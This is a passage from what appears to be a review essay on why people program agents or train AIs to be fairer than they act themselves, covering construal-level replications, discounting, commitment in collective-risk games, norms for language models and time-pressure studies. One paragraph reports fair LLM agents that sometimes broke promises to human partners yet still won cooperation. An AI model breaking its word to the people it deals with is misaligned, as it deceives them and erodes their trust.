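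The most relevant evidence comes from Agerström and Fredrik Björklund. In the five experiments of *Moral concerns are greater for temporally distant events*, people thought about situations in which selfish and altruistic motives conflict. When the situation was further in the future, they said they would be more likely to act altruistically and would feel guiltier about acting selfishly, and they were more willing to commit to the altruistic choice. The effect appeared mainly among people with strong moral values, so distance seems to help people apply principles they already hold. In *Temporal Distance and Moral Concerns* (2009), the same researchers found that people also judged others' wrongdoing more harshly when it lay further in the future. But much of this evidence is about what people say they would do, and they can say they would act altruistically without giving anything up.

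### Failed replications

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing such results. In *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*, Eyal, Liberman and Trope (2008) reported that people condemned offensive acts, such as eating one's dead dog, more strongly when they imagined the acts happening in a year rather than the next day. Gong and Medin (2012) repeated that experiment and found the opposite. They also varied abstraction directly by asking people to explain either why or how they would look after their health. Those who explained how, and so were thinking concretely, judged more harshly.

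Žeželj and Jokić (2014) tried to settle the disagreement in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* by running four experiments in Belgrade with materials from both teams. They found no effect of time on judgments of wrongdoing, even after combining their data with those of the Israeli and American laboratories (210 people). Social distance had the effect the theory predicts, with students rating acts as more wrong from another person's viewpoint (3.91 on a five-point scale) than from their own (3.47). But abstract thinking made people more lenient, as Gong and Medin had found.

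In their reply, *Thinking of why a transgression occurred may draw attention to extenuating circumstances* (2014), the original researchers suggest that asking why someone did something can bring excuses to mind. They also acknowledge that the effects of time have been inconsistent. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory less useful for predicting instructions, because a principal who thinks abstractly might focus on principles and write a stricter instruction, or think of excuses and write a more lenient one.

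The largest test examined an earlier step in the theory, the claim that distance makes people think more abstractly. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), including Agerström, collected data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories. Participants imagined everyday actions as near or remote, and chose between an abstract and a concrete description of each. The table gives the effect of distance in standard deviations. A positive number means people chose the abstract description more often for remote actions.

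| What participants imagined | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Acting next year instead of tomorrow | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Living in a distant city instead of a nearby one | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Helping a friend whose move was unlikely instead of likely | – | 0.03 |
| Somebody unlike them acting, instead of somebody like them | – | −0.27 |

Only time had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction, and it was tiny. On average, people chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. An experiment would need almost 5,000 people to detect a difference of that size reliably, but the typical earlier experiment on this question had 70. Social distance had the reverse of the predicted effect, but this disappeared once the researchers controlled for how nice the descriptions sounded. The abstract descriptions sounded nicer, and people describe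 those who resemble them in nicer terms.

The theory's defenders dispute these results. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, attributes them to inattentive participants, poor translations, and weak or confusing ways of creating distance. It also reports a reanalysis and a new experiment in which time does affect abstraction. Some of these complaints are reasonable, since 17 per cent of participants failed a question about what they had just read. But when Calderon and colleagues excluded those participants, the effect of time was the same size. They also showed that their instructions made events feel much more remote, although they tested this on participants from a different one of the four experiments.

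A broader check produced similar results. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference talk, reports that 19 of 20 randomly selected studies failed to replicate in samples two and a half times as large as the originals.

Distance could still make people fairer without making them think abstractly, because a remote reward may be less tempting. Calderon and colleagues did not measure behaviour, so their study does not rule this out. But the idea that distance makes principals fairer by leading them to see the game in terms of principles has lost most of its support.

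### Giving later

People tend to give less weight to costs they will bear later. Suppose that refusing a charity collector would cause a woman 2 units of embarrassment, while donating would cost her 3. If she has to pay now, she refuses. If she can pay in two months, and she gives a cost that far away only 60 per cent of its weight, the donation counts as 1.8 and she agrees. She does not care more about the charity than before. When the payment is due it will cost her 3 again, so she would prefer a promise she can cancel.

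Anna Breman's field experiments in Sweden fit the first part of this view. Charities asked monthly donors to increase their donations either immediately or after a delay, and donors agreed to larger increases when the increase was delayed.

However, Kovářík (2009) found in *Giving it now or later* that dictators in a dictator game gave less when they and the recipients had to wait equally long for their payments. The delay shouldn't have mattered if people discounted both payments in the same way. In his 2008 working paper, he also reported that short delays had no effect and only long delays made dictators more selfish.

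People also seem to give less when only the recipient's benefit is delayed. According to *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, people feel less empathy for suffering further in the future, and they donated less to a charity that helps in the future than to a similar one that helps now. The decline in empathy was smaller when the researchers prompted people to imagine the future suffering vividly.

Kölle and Wenner ran the most direct test of whether people are more generous about the future than about the present. Participants divided work between themselves and another person. They gave extra weight to avoiding their own work now, which is called present bias, but did not show this bias when choosing for others. Kölle and Wenner found no evidence that participants took on a larger share of the work when it lay in the future, although this difference in bias would lead one to expect it.

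Delay can explain little about the ticket games. A principal programmed her agent shortly before the game, and using an agent did not postpone her prize. If she faced less temptation than someone playing directly, it was because she had not yet seen an offer.

### Calm and heated states

That difference may still matter, because calm people tend to underestimate how strongly anger or desire will affect them. George Loewenstein, a co-author of the 2010 experiments on delegation, called this the hot-cold empathy gap. A responder who fills in a list of answers is calm, so she may believe she would never accept 3 tickets and fail to foresee how attractive they will look when she can have them immediately.

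Anger should have the opposite effect. A responder may refuse an insulting offer in anger and regret it later, so a pause should make her more willing to accept. In 2011, Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel found that responders accepted fewer than a fifth of low offers when they decided immediately, but well over half after a delay of about ten minutes. Ronald Bosman, Joep Sonnemans and Marcel Zeelenberg had earlier found no such effect after an hour, so the result may depend on the circumstances.

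In three experiments, de Melo and colleagues found that people instruct their agents to accept fewer unfair offers than they accept themselves. If calm mainly removed anger, we would expect the opposite. The results fit the theory only if programming an agent weakens the attraction of the tickets more than it weakens the anger. This is possible because a responder who has paused still has a real offer in front of her, and the tickets may tempt her as much as before. When she writes an instruction, no one has yet insulted her or offered her tickets.

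### One word for two kinds of distance

Distance is also the standard explanation for why people act selfishly through intermediaries. De Melo and colleagues cite research on drug companies that raise prices steeply through intermediaries, which angers customers less than raising them directly. They also cite experiments in which people gave less when fully anonymous and more to friends than to strangers.

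The same researchers have used distance to predict opposite results. In the 2016 paper, they first reasoned that an agent puts its owner further from the other player, so people should offer less when they use one. They then used construal level theory to argue that distance makes people consider the bigger picture, which should lead them to offer more.

Both predictions can be right, because they are about distance from different things. A principal can be far from her own temptation, which makes fairness easier, or far from the person her choice affects, which makes selfishness easier. The earlier example of a proposer with 20 tickets shows how these interact. If *s* is still the weight on each ticket she keeps, and *w* is a new weight on her dislike of an unequal split, she chooses the offer *x* that maximises

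*s*(20 − *x*) − *w*(10 − *x*)²/8,

which is *x* = 10 − 4*s*/*w*.

| Situation | *s* | *w* | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct play | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Further from her own tickets | ½ | 1 | 8 |
| Further from the other player | 1 | ½ | 2 |
| Further from both | ½ | ½ | 6 |

Her offer depends only on the ratio of the two weights, so an agent that distances her equally from both leaves it unchanged. A study could therefore find no effect even if each kind of distance had a large effect on its own. Someone who knows the result can also explain it by saying that the relevant distance grew more. To be useful, the theory has to predict in advance which distance will grow more.

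For responders, the two kinds of distance are harder to tell apart, because a responder in the ultimatum game will refuse an offer more readily if she cares less about her own tickets, but also if she cares less about the proposer's. As evidence for the second effect, De Melo and colleagues mention a study in which people were more willing to accept unfair offers from friends than from strangers.

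The impunity game better distinguishes between distance from one's own tickets and distance from the other player, because the proposer loses nothing when a responder refuses. If responders were just indifferent to the proposer's losses, they would have no extra reason to refuse. Responders with agents were stricter in this game too, which suggests that they were more distant from their own tickets. People also made slightly higher offers through agents and cooperated more when they programmed cars. Both results support the same explanation, since distance from the other players should have reduced offers and cooperation.

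### The 2018 measurement

In their second 2018 experiment, de Melo and colleagues asked responders eight questions about their opponent, such as whether they could relate to them or might become close friends. They averaged the answers, which ran from 1 to 7, and interpreted a higher score as more distance. Responders with an agent scored 3.20 and those in direct play 2.70, a gap of about half a standard deviation (p = .001). Yet those with agents accepted fewer unfair offers.

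De Melo and colleagues conclude that programming an agent made people fairer despite making their opponent seem more distant. If they read the scores correctly, feeling closer to their opponent can't be why people became fairer. But "despite" is too strong, at least for the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer hurts the opponent. Responders may have refused more offers partly because the opponent seemed distant.

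It is also uncertain whether a higher score means more distance. Seven of the eight questions ask about closeness, and only one asks whether the opponent would be a stranger. The article doesn't mention reversing any answers before averaging them. If nobody reversed them, a higher score means less distance, so people with agents felt closer to their opponents, and greater distance could not explain the extra refusals. The answers were quite likely not reversed, because both groups' averages are below the scale's midpoint of 4. If the scores measured distance, both groups would have felt rather close to an anonymous stranger who had treated them unfairly.

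Scores on the distance scale also did not differ reliably between human opponents and agents that represented other people (2.89 against 2.97, p = .600). Responders accepted unfair offers from both about equally often, but proposers in the first experiment offered 7.27 tickets to humans and 6.34 to agents. De Melo and colleagues attribute the lower offers to agents to distance, which they did not measure among proposers. They also do not report whether the responders who felt most distant refused the most offers.

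None of the eight questions is about the tickets, so the answers don't show whether people with agents were less tempted by them. The closest evidence is the less prominent selfish reward in the car experiments. A direct test would involve asking responders how much they wanted the 3 tickets, as well as how close they felt to the person offering them.

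## The view that an agent changes the game and the norms

On this view, a principal wants the same things whether she acts herself or through an agent, but using an agent changes her situation. Her choice is binding, her agent may have to deal with many people, and others may expect different conduct from it. These differences could lead her to give fairer instructions than she would follow herself. Similarly, a tenant who pays her share of the electricity bill by hand might hold back in protest after a flatmate misses a payment. If she has set up a standing order, she keeps paying because she has given up the chance to react, though she is no more generous than before.

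### Binding instructions

In a game with several rounds, people who play directly have many chances to abandon a good plan. They may be tempted to keep the next contribution for themselves, or feel betrayed by someone who has contributed nothing and stop contributing too. A principal who can't change her agent during the game can't act on either impulse. Fernández Domingos and colleagues therefore describe agents as commitment devices, arrangements that hold people to an earlier choice.

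The table shows how often groups reached the target of 120 units in their collective-risk game.

| Who made the contributions | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six ready-made agents that people picked | 15 | 86.7% |
| Six agents that people customised | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

The improvement looks large, but there were few groups. Across both kinds of agent, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people. If agents made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The 12 groups of people also came from a separate experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to play directly or through an agent.

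The instructions were not especially generous. Of the people who customised an agent, 31 per cent had it pay 2 units in every round, which is the fair share, and 8 per cent had it pay nothing. The largest group, 41 per cent, wrote rules that compensate, paying more when the others have paid too little. Such an agent makes up for free riders, whereas a person who feels betrayed would punish them. But it also pays less when others are willing to pay more, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider such strategies mostly selfish. Groups could therefore succeed more often without anyone becoming kinder. Payoffs also varied more when people used agents, so some principals probably profited from other people's contributions.

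People who played directly usually began by paying 2 units, but fewer did so as the game went on. In the groups that failed, more players paid nothing between the fourth and sixth rounds. They may have lost patience with free riders or been waiting to see whether the others would pay. Either way, an agent with a fixed contribution would have kept paying. Most people who had used an agent still said they would rather play themselves next time, though those who had customised theirs were less reluctant to use one again.

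Being bound by an agent's instructions can't fully explain why people make those instructions fairer. In the self-driving car experiments that Cosmos describes, people cooperated more even when they could reprogram their vehicles. And in a one-round game, a proposer who offers tickets can't take the offer back in direct play either, so using an agent doesn't commit her any further.

### Willing to pay, but missing the target

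Terrucha and colleagues tested the commitment explanation with a larger sample of 460 people in 115 groups of four. Each group had to raise 80 units. In some groups, players could pay 0, 2 or 4 units a round, while in others they could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. Principals told their agents what to pay first and how to respond to the other players' average contribution. They could also have the agent switch to a second set of responses once the common account reached a certain level.

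With three possible contributions, groups that used agents contributed more than groups that played directly (p = .006), but they were no more likely to reach the target. With five, the two kinds of group contributed about the same amount, but about half of the groups with agents reached the target, compared with 91 per cent of those that played directly.

The number of options mainly affected people who played directly. If the only options are 0, 2 and 4, someone who wants to pay slightly less than 2 has to pay nothing, and the others may take this as an insult. If she can pay 1, they may be more forgiving. Terrucha and colleagues suggest this is why people cooperated so well when they had five options. If so, agents contributed more than direct players in the restricted game partly because having fewer options made direct players cooperate less.

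The agents failed because their rules were imprecise. In a second game with three options, groups with agents contributed 79.85 units on average, almost exactly the target. But their totals varied widely, and any group that fell short of the target failed, even if it collected 78 units.

The simpler rules in the earlier experiment show how easily this can happen. Suppose all six principals choose an agent that pays 4 units if the others paid less than 10 in total in the previous round, and nothing otherwise. If every agent pays 4 in the first round, the group pays 24 in each odd-numbered round and reaches exactly 120. If every agent starts with 2, the group pays 12 in the first round and 24 in each later odd-numbered round, so it ends with 108. All six principals were willing to pay, but they will probably lose everything because their agents started with 2 instead of 4. Six people playing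 directly would see 108 units in the account before the last round and could each pay another 2 to reach 120.

This chance to correct course may explain why the experiment contradicts an earlier model by some of the same researchers. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024) summarises the model, in which people who play directly sometimes make mistakes in carrying out their strategy, while agents carry out theirs perfectly, even if it was badly chosen. In the model, groups with agents succeed more often over a wide range of error rates, though they don't always contribute more. Players in the experiment also made mistakes, but they could repair them.

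### What principals changed when they could reprogram

Principals could rewrite their instructions before the surprise second game, which they played in the same groups. Principals whose group had failed raised their contributions, and those whose group had succeeded lowered them (p < .001 for the difference). People who played directly contributed less on average in the second game, whether their group had failed or succeeded in the first. Direct-play groups that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded (p = .03), but this comparison includes only seven failed groups.

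The researchers conclude that principals were correcting errors and did not hold grudges. But chance could explain much of this pattern. Failed groups had paid too little, and many successful groups had paid more than they needed to. If every principal had written a new rule without thinking about the first game, failed groups would still have tended to pay more the second time and successful groups less. Consistent with this, the second-game totals of groups with agents did not depend reliably on whether they had succeeded in the first game.

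Still, there is no sign that principals retaliated when they could. Their first instructions no longer bound them, so something else must have held them back. Perhaps they were calmer because they had not made each payment themselves. They could also see between the games how the others had programmed their agents. Only 16 of the 284 principals had written a rule that always paid the same amount, so a player who had received little help could often see that her partner's agent would have paid more in other circumstances.

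### Commitments that others can see

A hidden commitment can protect a principal from her own lapses, but it can't reassure anybody else. Suppose a player in the stag hunt instructs her agent to hunt the stag. If her partner sees the instruction, he can safely hunt it too, and both earn 8 units. If he can't see it and has no other reason to expect it, he faces the same risk as before and may well hunt hares. If he does, she earns 1 unit instead of the 5 she would have earned from hares.

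Different commitments help in other games. In Snowdrift, if a driver's partner can see that her agent will never dig, she can expect him to clear the road alone, because he earns 2 by digging and nothing otherwise. She then earns 6, more than the 4 she would get if they shared the work. In a single prisoner's dilemma, if she visibly promises to cooperate whatever happens, a selfish partner knows he can exploit her. She needs a conditional instruction, such as "cooperate only if the other agent has the same instruction", and her partner has to know about it.

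A responder in the ultimatum game also gains from a visible commitment, but the commitment doesn't have to be fair. If the proposer knows that the responder's agent will refuse anything below 10 tickets, a selfish proposer will offer 10. She could also demand 19, since he would rather keep one ticket than none. A refusal can't influence his offer if he learns about it only afterward. In the impunity game even a visible threat is useless, because he loses nothing when she refuses. Yet de Melo and colleagues found that responders with agents were stricter in both games, so the bargaining value of a commitment can't be their only reason.

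### An agent that meets many people

People may also make their agents fair because they expect the agents to deal with many people, perhaps repeatedly. A driver who cuts in front of a stranger may never meet that person again, but a company whose cars all do this will soon get a reputation for it. In repeated dealings, fairness can be in the principal's own interest.

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier show when this is so. Two players who always cooperate earn 5 units each per round. A player who betrays her partner earns 8 once and 3 in every later round, if he never cooperates with her again. Let *δ* be the probability that they will meet for another round. She does at least as well by cooperating if

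5/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 8 + 3*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 3/5. If there is at least a 60 per cent chance of another round each time, even a selfish player should cooperate with a partner who retaliates like this.

In the ticket experiments *δ* was zero, because participants expected to meet each counterpart only once, so de Melo and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely. Meeting only once removes the strategic reason for fairness, but participants may still have applied habits from ordinary life, where agents and people usually deal with each other again. Such habits seem unlikely to explain the whole difference, since responders who wrote down their answers in advance were just as strict, though they had no agent that could outlast the game.

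Acting fairly may be in one's own interest even within a single meeting if the partner can respond to it. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas against AI agents after exchanging messages with them. The agents were selfish, cooperative or fair, and only the fair ones received as much cooperation as human partners usually do. The fair agents sometimes broke their promises but still established cooperation as a norm. A selfish principal who knew this would have good reason to choose a fair agent. In the ticket games, however, proposers and responders could not talk beforehand, and each made only one decision.

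### Different standards for machines

Social norms could also change when a machine makes the decision. If people think that an agent should share more than a person should, a principal who always follows the norm will instruct her agent to share more than she would herself.

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured these standards directly. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated how socially appropriate it would be for a dictator to give away each whole-pound amount out of £10. Half rated decisions made by a person, and the rest rated decisions that a person had delegated to a language model. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer in their group, which gave them reason to report the prevailing norm and not just their own opinion.

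Both groups rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice. But participants rated eight of the eleven possible divisions as less appropriate when the model made them, including every division that left the dictator with more than half. Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people expect a model to be more generous.

Participants' ratings don't quite support this. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated a model 0.21 lower than a person for giving £4, 0.20 lower for giving £5 (an equal split), and 0.10 lower for giving nothing. The advantage of an equal split over giving nothing was about 0.1 smaller for a model, so a principal who cared about these ratings would have slightly less reason to choose an equal split when using a model. Perhaps participants mainly disliked the decision to delegate.

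Niszczota and Antoniou also describe a standard model of how norms affect choices, in which a person loses satisfaction according to the square of her shortfall from the norm. Applied to a dictator with 20 tickets, she chooses the offer *x* that maximises

(20 − *x*) − *γ*(*c*\* − *x*)²,

where *c*\* is the amount that the norm requires and *γ* measures how much she cares about it. The best offer is *x* = *c*\* − 1/(2*γ*). If *γ* is 1/8 and the norm is an equal split, she offers 6. For her to offer 8 through an agent with the same *γ*, the norm would have to rise to 12 tickets, more than half. The experiment found no such rise.

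Their second experiment, with 1,505 people in the United States, was about refusing offers in the ultimatum game. Participants thought it about as appropriate for a model to refuse on somebody's behalf as for a person to refuse (p = .171 for the difference). They seem to allow an agent to enforce fairness but not to expect it to be stricter than a person, so this norm can't explain why responders with agents refused more offers. Participants did find it more appropriate to refuse an offer of more than half when a model had made it. They apparently thought a model shouldn't be so generous at its principal's expense.

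These experiments measured what people consider appropriate when a model makes the decision. In the ticket games, the principal decided and the agent only carried out her choice, so different norms may apply.

### What people expect of other people's agents

Even if norms and values stay the same, people may expect less from partners who use agents. In the mixed groups studied by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 80 per cent of people in failed groups thought the humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. In successful groups, 48 per cent thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed about 8 per cent more. A modest majority across all these groups, 28 of 48 people, underrated the agents, and people in failed groups may have been looking for someone to blame.

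Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that fairness, trust and cooperation fell when people knew that ChatGPT was making their partner's decisions. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that people behaved normally when they were unsure whether an AI was involved, so the harm can depend on people knowing about the agent. But people may cooperate less with an AI because they care less about their partner, rather than because they expect less from their partner. Von Schenk and colleagues found that people showed little concern for a machine partner when they weren't told who would receive its earnings.

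In RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), delegating increased prosocial choices in the dictator game but reduced cooperation in the three games where a player must predict what her partner will do. Low expectations could help explain these results.

A player who dislikes unequal payoffs might subtract the whole gap from her own payoff when she is behind, and three-quarters of it when she is ahead. The table uses the payoffs given earlier to show how likely her partner must be to cooperate before she cooperates, and compares her with a player who cares only about her own payoff.

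| Game | Player who dislikes inequality | Selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Above 80% | Never cooperates |
| Stag hunt | Above 57% | Above 57% |
| Snowdrift | Above 67% | Below 50% |

If the player who dislikes inequality thinks that 85 per cent of people cooperate but only 50 per cent of agents do, she will cooperate with people in all three games and with agents in none. In the dictator game she will split the money equally either way.

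This account explains why cooperation might fall but not why dictators gave more. It also works only if many players dislike inequality, because a selfish player in Snowdrift becomes more willing to dig when she expects her partner not to. And it applies only if participants believed that their partners were using agents too, and RC Trust doesn't report whether they did.

The collective-risk experiments partly test this view, because low expectations should have opposite effects at different levels of risk. Suppose a player expects the others to leave the group 24 units short. If she pays the 24, she keeps 16 for certain. If she pays nothing, she keeps an average of 4 when the risk is 90 per cent and 20 when it is 50 per cent. A selfish player should therefore make up the shortfall at the higher risk but not at the lower one. The many compensating agents in the first experiment fit this prediction.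 In the second, where the risk was 50 per cent, principals who expected little from the others should have contributed less than people who played directly, but they did not.

To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to control what participants expect. For example, they could tell everyone that 85 per cent of partners cooperate, whether those partners play directly or through agents. If low expectations caused the drop, delegating should no longer reduce cooperation.

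## Whether time to think or sight of the results changes what people choose

The four explanations predict different behavior when people have longer to decide, know that others are watching, see how a choice turned out, or can change it. The table shows how each explanation predicts a woman would respond if she had instructed her agent to be fairer than she is herself.

| Explanation | More time before acting directly | An audience | Seeing the outcome | A chance to revise the instruction |
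|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered preference | Acts more like her instruction | Little change | Changes only if she learns something | Keeps the fair instruction |
| Image | Little change | Fairer | Less fair if fairness proves expensive | Less fair in private, but not in public |
| Distance | Little change while the money is in front of her | Little change | Less fair, because the gain or loss is now vivid | Less fair if the money is in front of her |
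| Changed game and norms | Little change | Fairer only if other players can react to what they see | Responds to what the others did | Responds to what the others did |

Researchers have run dozens of experiments on how time to think affects people's choices, most of them without agents. If people write fairer instructions because they have thought more, people who play directly should also become fairer when they have more time.

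### Hurried choices

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported the opposite, that people are more generous when they have to decide quickly. They argued that people learn from everyday life that cooperation benefits them and so cooperate by habit. With time to think, people notice that a stranger in a laboratory can neither reward nor punish them, so they keep more of the money. If this is right, people should be more selfish when they take their time writing an agent's instructions than when they choose on the spot.

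Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated one of these experiments in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people. Each participant received $4, or a similar sum in local currency, and decided how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the fund and split it equally among four people, so anyone who contributed a dollar got 50 cents back. Some participants had to choose in less than 10 seconds, and the others had to wait at least 10 seconds before deciding.

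The result depends on whether people who broke the time limits are counted. About 66 per cent of the hurried participants missed the deadline, while only 7.5 per cent of the others answered too soon. Hurried people contributed 10.37 percentage points more than the others when the researchers left out everyone who broke the limits, as the 2012 paper had done, but 0.37 points less when they counted everyone.

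Excluding people who miss a deadline can make time pressure appear to change contributions when it doesn't. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and contribute 70 per cent of their money, and the other half decide slowly and contribute 50 per cent, whatever the time limit. A hurried group and a delayed group will then both contribute 60 per cent on average. But if the researchers drop everyone who missed the deadline, only the quick deciders remain in the hurried group, and its average rises to 70 per cent.

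Counting everyone also has a drawback, because a deadline can't affect people who ignore it. Still, if hurrying had raised contributions by 10 points among the third who met the deadline, the whole hurried group should have contributed about 3.5 points more.

Pooled results have moved in the same direction. In 2016 Rand combined 51 studies with 15,850 people and found that intuition increased cooperation in games where keeping the money always pays. In a larger set of 82 experiments with 29,315 people, encouraging intuition raised cooperation by only about 2 percentage points, and even that depended on six experiments that told people to rely on emotion over reason. Participants who read such an instruction may guess what the experimenters hope to see. *Altruism, fast and slow?* combines 22 studies of altruistic giving, with more than 12,000 people, and reports an effect very close to zero.

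Time pressure also causes mistakes, which can look like generosity. Merkel and Lohse (2018), in *Is fairness intuitive?*, use a model in which a person doesn't know at once which of two options she prefers. She forms a series of noisy impressions of how much she would like each one, adds up the differences, and decides when the total clearly favours one option. A deadline makes her decide on a smaller total. This hardly matters if she has a strong preference, but if she is almost indifferent, she may easily pick the option she likes less.

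A deadline can make fairness look instinctive just by causing mistakes. Suppose that 30 people out of 100 strongly prefer the fair option and 70 slightly prefer the selfish one. If a deadline makes a fifth of the 70 choose the option they like less, and none of the 30, fair choices rise from 30 to 44. If the fair people had the weak preferences instead, the same deadline could make selfishness look instinctive. Merkel and Lohse allowed for this by varying how attractive the fair option was, and found that time pressure did not consistently make people fairer. People who changed their choice when they had more time were often close to indifferent. Careless choices in direct play could likewise explain some of the gap between instructions and direct play, without any difference in what people want.

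### A minute of thought

Most of these experiments compare hurried people with others who had more time. *Please Take a Minute* (Kessler, Kivimaki and colleagues, 2023) followed the same people as they changed their minds. Participants decided whether to give up $1 so that another person would receive $*X*, with *X* ranging from 0 to 10. They played ten dictator games and ten prisoner's dilemmas, in which the other person had the same choice.

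In the main version, participants had one minute per game to enter an answer and could change it as often as they liked. The experimenters picked one game and one of its 60 seconds at random, and paid according to the answer on the screen at that second. If there was no answer, both players got nothing. Participants therefore had good reason to enter their first inclination quickly and to change it as soon as they preferred something else.

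People's answers came to depend more on how much good the dollar would do. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change, from first answer to last, in the share of people who gave up the dollar.

| | The other person receives nothing | The other person receives $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | −2.7 | +8.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −6.2 | +5.9 |

Earlier experiments on speed mostly used a prisoner's dilemma in which a dollar becomes two. In this study, people also became less generous in that game after thinking, so the earlier conclusion that thinking makes people selfish may come partly from the choice of payoffs. In any given game, between 15 and 23 per cent of people changed their first answer.

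With time to think, the dictators seem to have changed their priorities, not just worked out what *X* meant. To check this, Kessler and colleagues had 94 other people move money between two accounts of their own, so the arithmetic was the same but generosity played no part. When *X* was 2 or more, these people changed their answers almost as often as the dictators did, but in no consistent direction, whereas the dictators' giving rose by 5 percentage points. Dictators who changed their minds also took about 8 seconds longer to reach their final answer.

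Caring about the total and caring about equality conflict when a responder receives a low offer in the ultimatum game. Refusing destroys all the tickets, so the more she cares about efficiency (the total), the more readily she should accept. Kessler and colleagues also cite Dyrkacz and Krawczyk, who found that people minded being behind less after more deliberation, and Capraro and colleagues, who found that intuition favours relative shares while deliberation favours efficiency. If programming an agent only made responders think more, these findings suggest they should accept more unfair offers, but responders with agents accepted fewer.

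So deliberation in general doesn't seem to make people fairer. It may move people in opposite directions, since two other studies that Kessler and colleagues cite found that, with thought, prosocial people became more selfish and selfish people became more prosocial. A minute is also a short time to deliberate, although Andersen and colleagues found that a whole day made no difference to generosity.

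A defender of the considered-preference view can reply that thinking about a single decision for a minute doesn't make people look for a rule they could justify, whereas writing an instruction might. But the amount of thinking doesn't predict fairness, so evidence for this reply would have to come from what people think about.

### Refusing when refusal never pays

It is also unclear why people who train an AI refuse low offers. In the 2023 experiments by Treiman and colleagues, the AI would later make offers, so people who refused low ones could have been indignant, acting on principle or holding out for better offers. Wouter Kool explained the refusals by the later gains, according to TRIADS, a data science institute at Washington University in St Louis that funded the group. But WashU Arts & Sciences quotes him suggesting that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".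 *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people kept refusing low offers after the training ended, but the experiments didn't establish why.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, removed the selfish reason for refusing. Their three experiments used the same game, but the AI would respond to offers instead of making them. The offers would come in a later session, from the participants themselves or from other participants.

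Suppose a participant is offered $3 out of $10 and will later make an offer to the AI she has trained. If she accepts, she gets $3, and an AI that copies her will later accept $3 out of another $10, leaving her $7. If she refuses, she gets nothing now, and an AI that has learned to insist on half will leave her only $5 later, so refusing costs her $5 in total. In the 2023 design, the same refusal would have cost her $3 but could have earned her $2 later by teaching the AI to offer $5 instead of $3.

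Participants rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this to mean that participants relied more on intuition, since someone who deliberated would have accepted to earn more both now and later.

The result is good evidence against shrewdness but weaker evidence for intuition, because people can deliberate about what is right as well as about what pays. One participant might refuse $3 out of sudden annoyance, while another might refuse it after thinking for five minutes and deciding that nobody should teach a machine to put up with unfair treatment. In the researchers' interpretation, people follow social norms without thinking, but people can also arrive at a norm by reasoning.

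Other research on the ultimatum game does favour the intuitive reading. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* links a reflective thinking style to accepting more unfair offers. It also cites experiments in which people accepted more of them after reappraising their emotions or taking a sedative, and refused more when they were sad. Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2017) found that reflection made prosocial people, but not most selfish people, more willing to accept unfair offers. If trainers are like other responders, many of their refusals probably come from feeling more than thought.

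A responder who thinks it over may accept $3 because her refusal would achieve nothing, but she may think refusing is worthwhile if she is training a machine that will copy her. Researchers can test whether trainers refuse on impulse or on principle by making them wait before they decide. Ten minutes of waiting should make trainers more willing to accept if they refuse on impulse, but should make no difference or make them stricter if they refuse on principle.

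### Changing an instruction after seeing the result

Principals in the collective-risk game changed their agents' contributions when they could reprogram them, and in RC Trust's four games people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had been profitable. Neither pattern shows which choice people considered right, though second thoughts may seem a better guide to that than how quickly people first decided.

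Suppose a dictator programs an agent to give away 8 of 20 tickets. She then sees that most other dictators kept 15 tickets while she kept 12, and she changes the instruction to 5. She may have learned something, such as that 5 is a normal gift among people like her, or that she had overestimated how much the recipient needed the tickets. Or she may still think 8 was right but find it painful to watch other people keep more. An experimenter can't tell these explanations apart from the change alone.

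An increase is no easier to interpret. If she raises her gift to 10 after meeting the recipient, she may have understood his situation better, or she may have felt embarrassed.

Researchers could separate learning from temptation by giving some principals the information without the loss. One group would see how its own agents did, and a second group, before playing, would see how a stranger's agent did with the same instruction. If both groups then cut their gifts by the same amount, the information is enough to explain the cut. If only the people who lost tickets cut their gifts, temptation becomes more likely, though someone with fewer tickets may sincerely believe that she owes less to others. The experimenters could check this by returning the lost tickets before she revises her instruction.

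Some people prefer to limit their own chance to reconsider. Silvia Saccardo and Marta Serra-Garcia studied this in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?* (2023), with more than 9,000 participants. Advisers recommended one of two products to a client and earned a commission if they recommended a particular one. They could assess the products' quality either before or after learning which one paid the commission. Assessing quality first makes it harder to talk oneself into recommending the profitable product.

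About 30 per cent of advisers preferred the order that protected their judgement, while more than 40 per cent preferred the order that made it easier to fool themselves, even when they had to give something up for it. Protection from self-deception reduced self-serving advice only among advisers who had wanted that protection.

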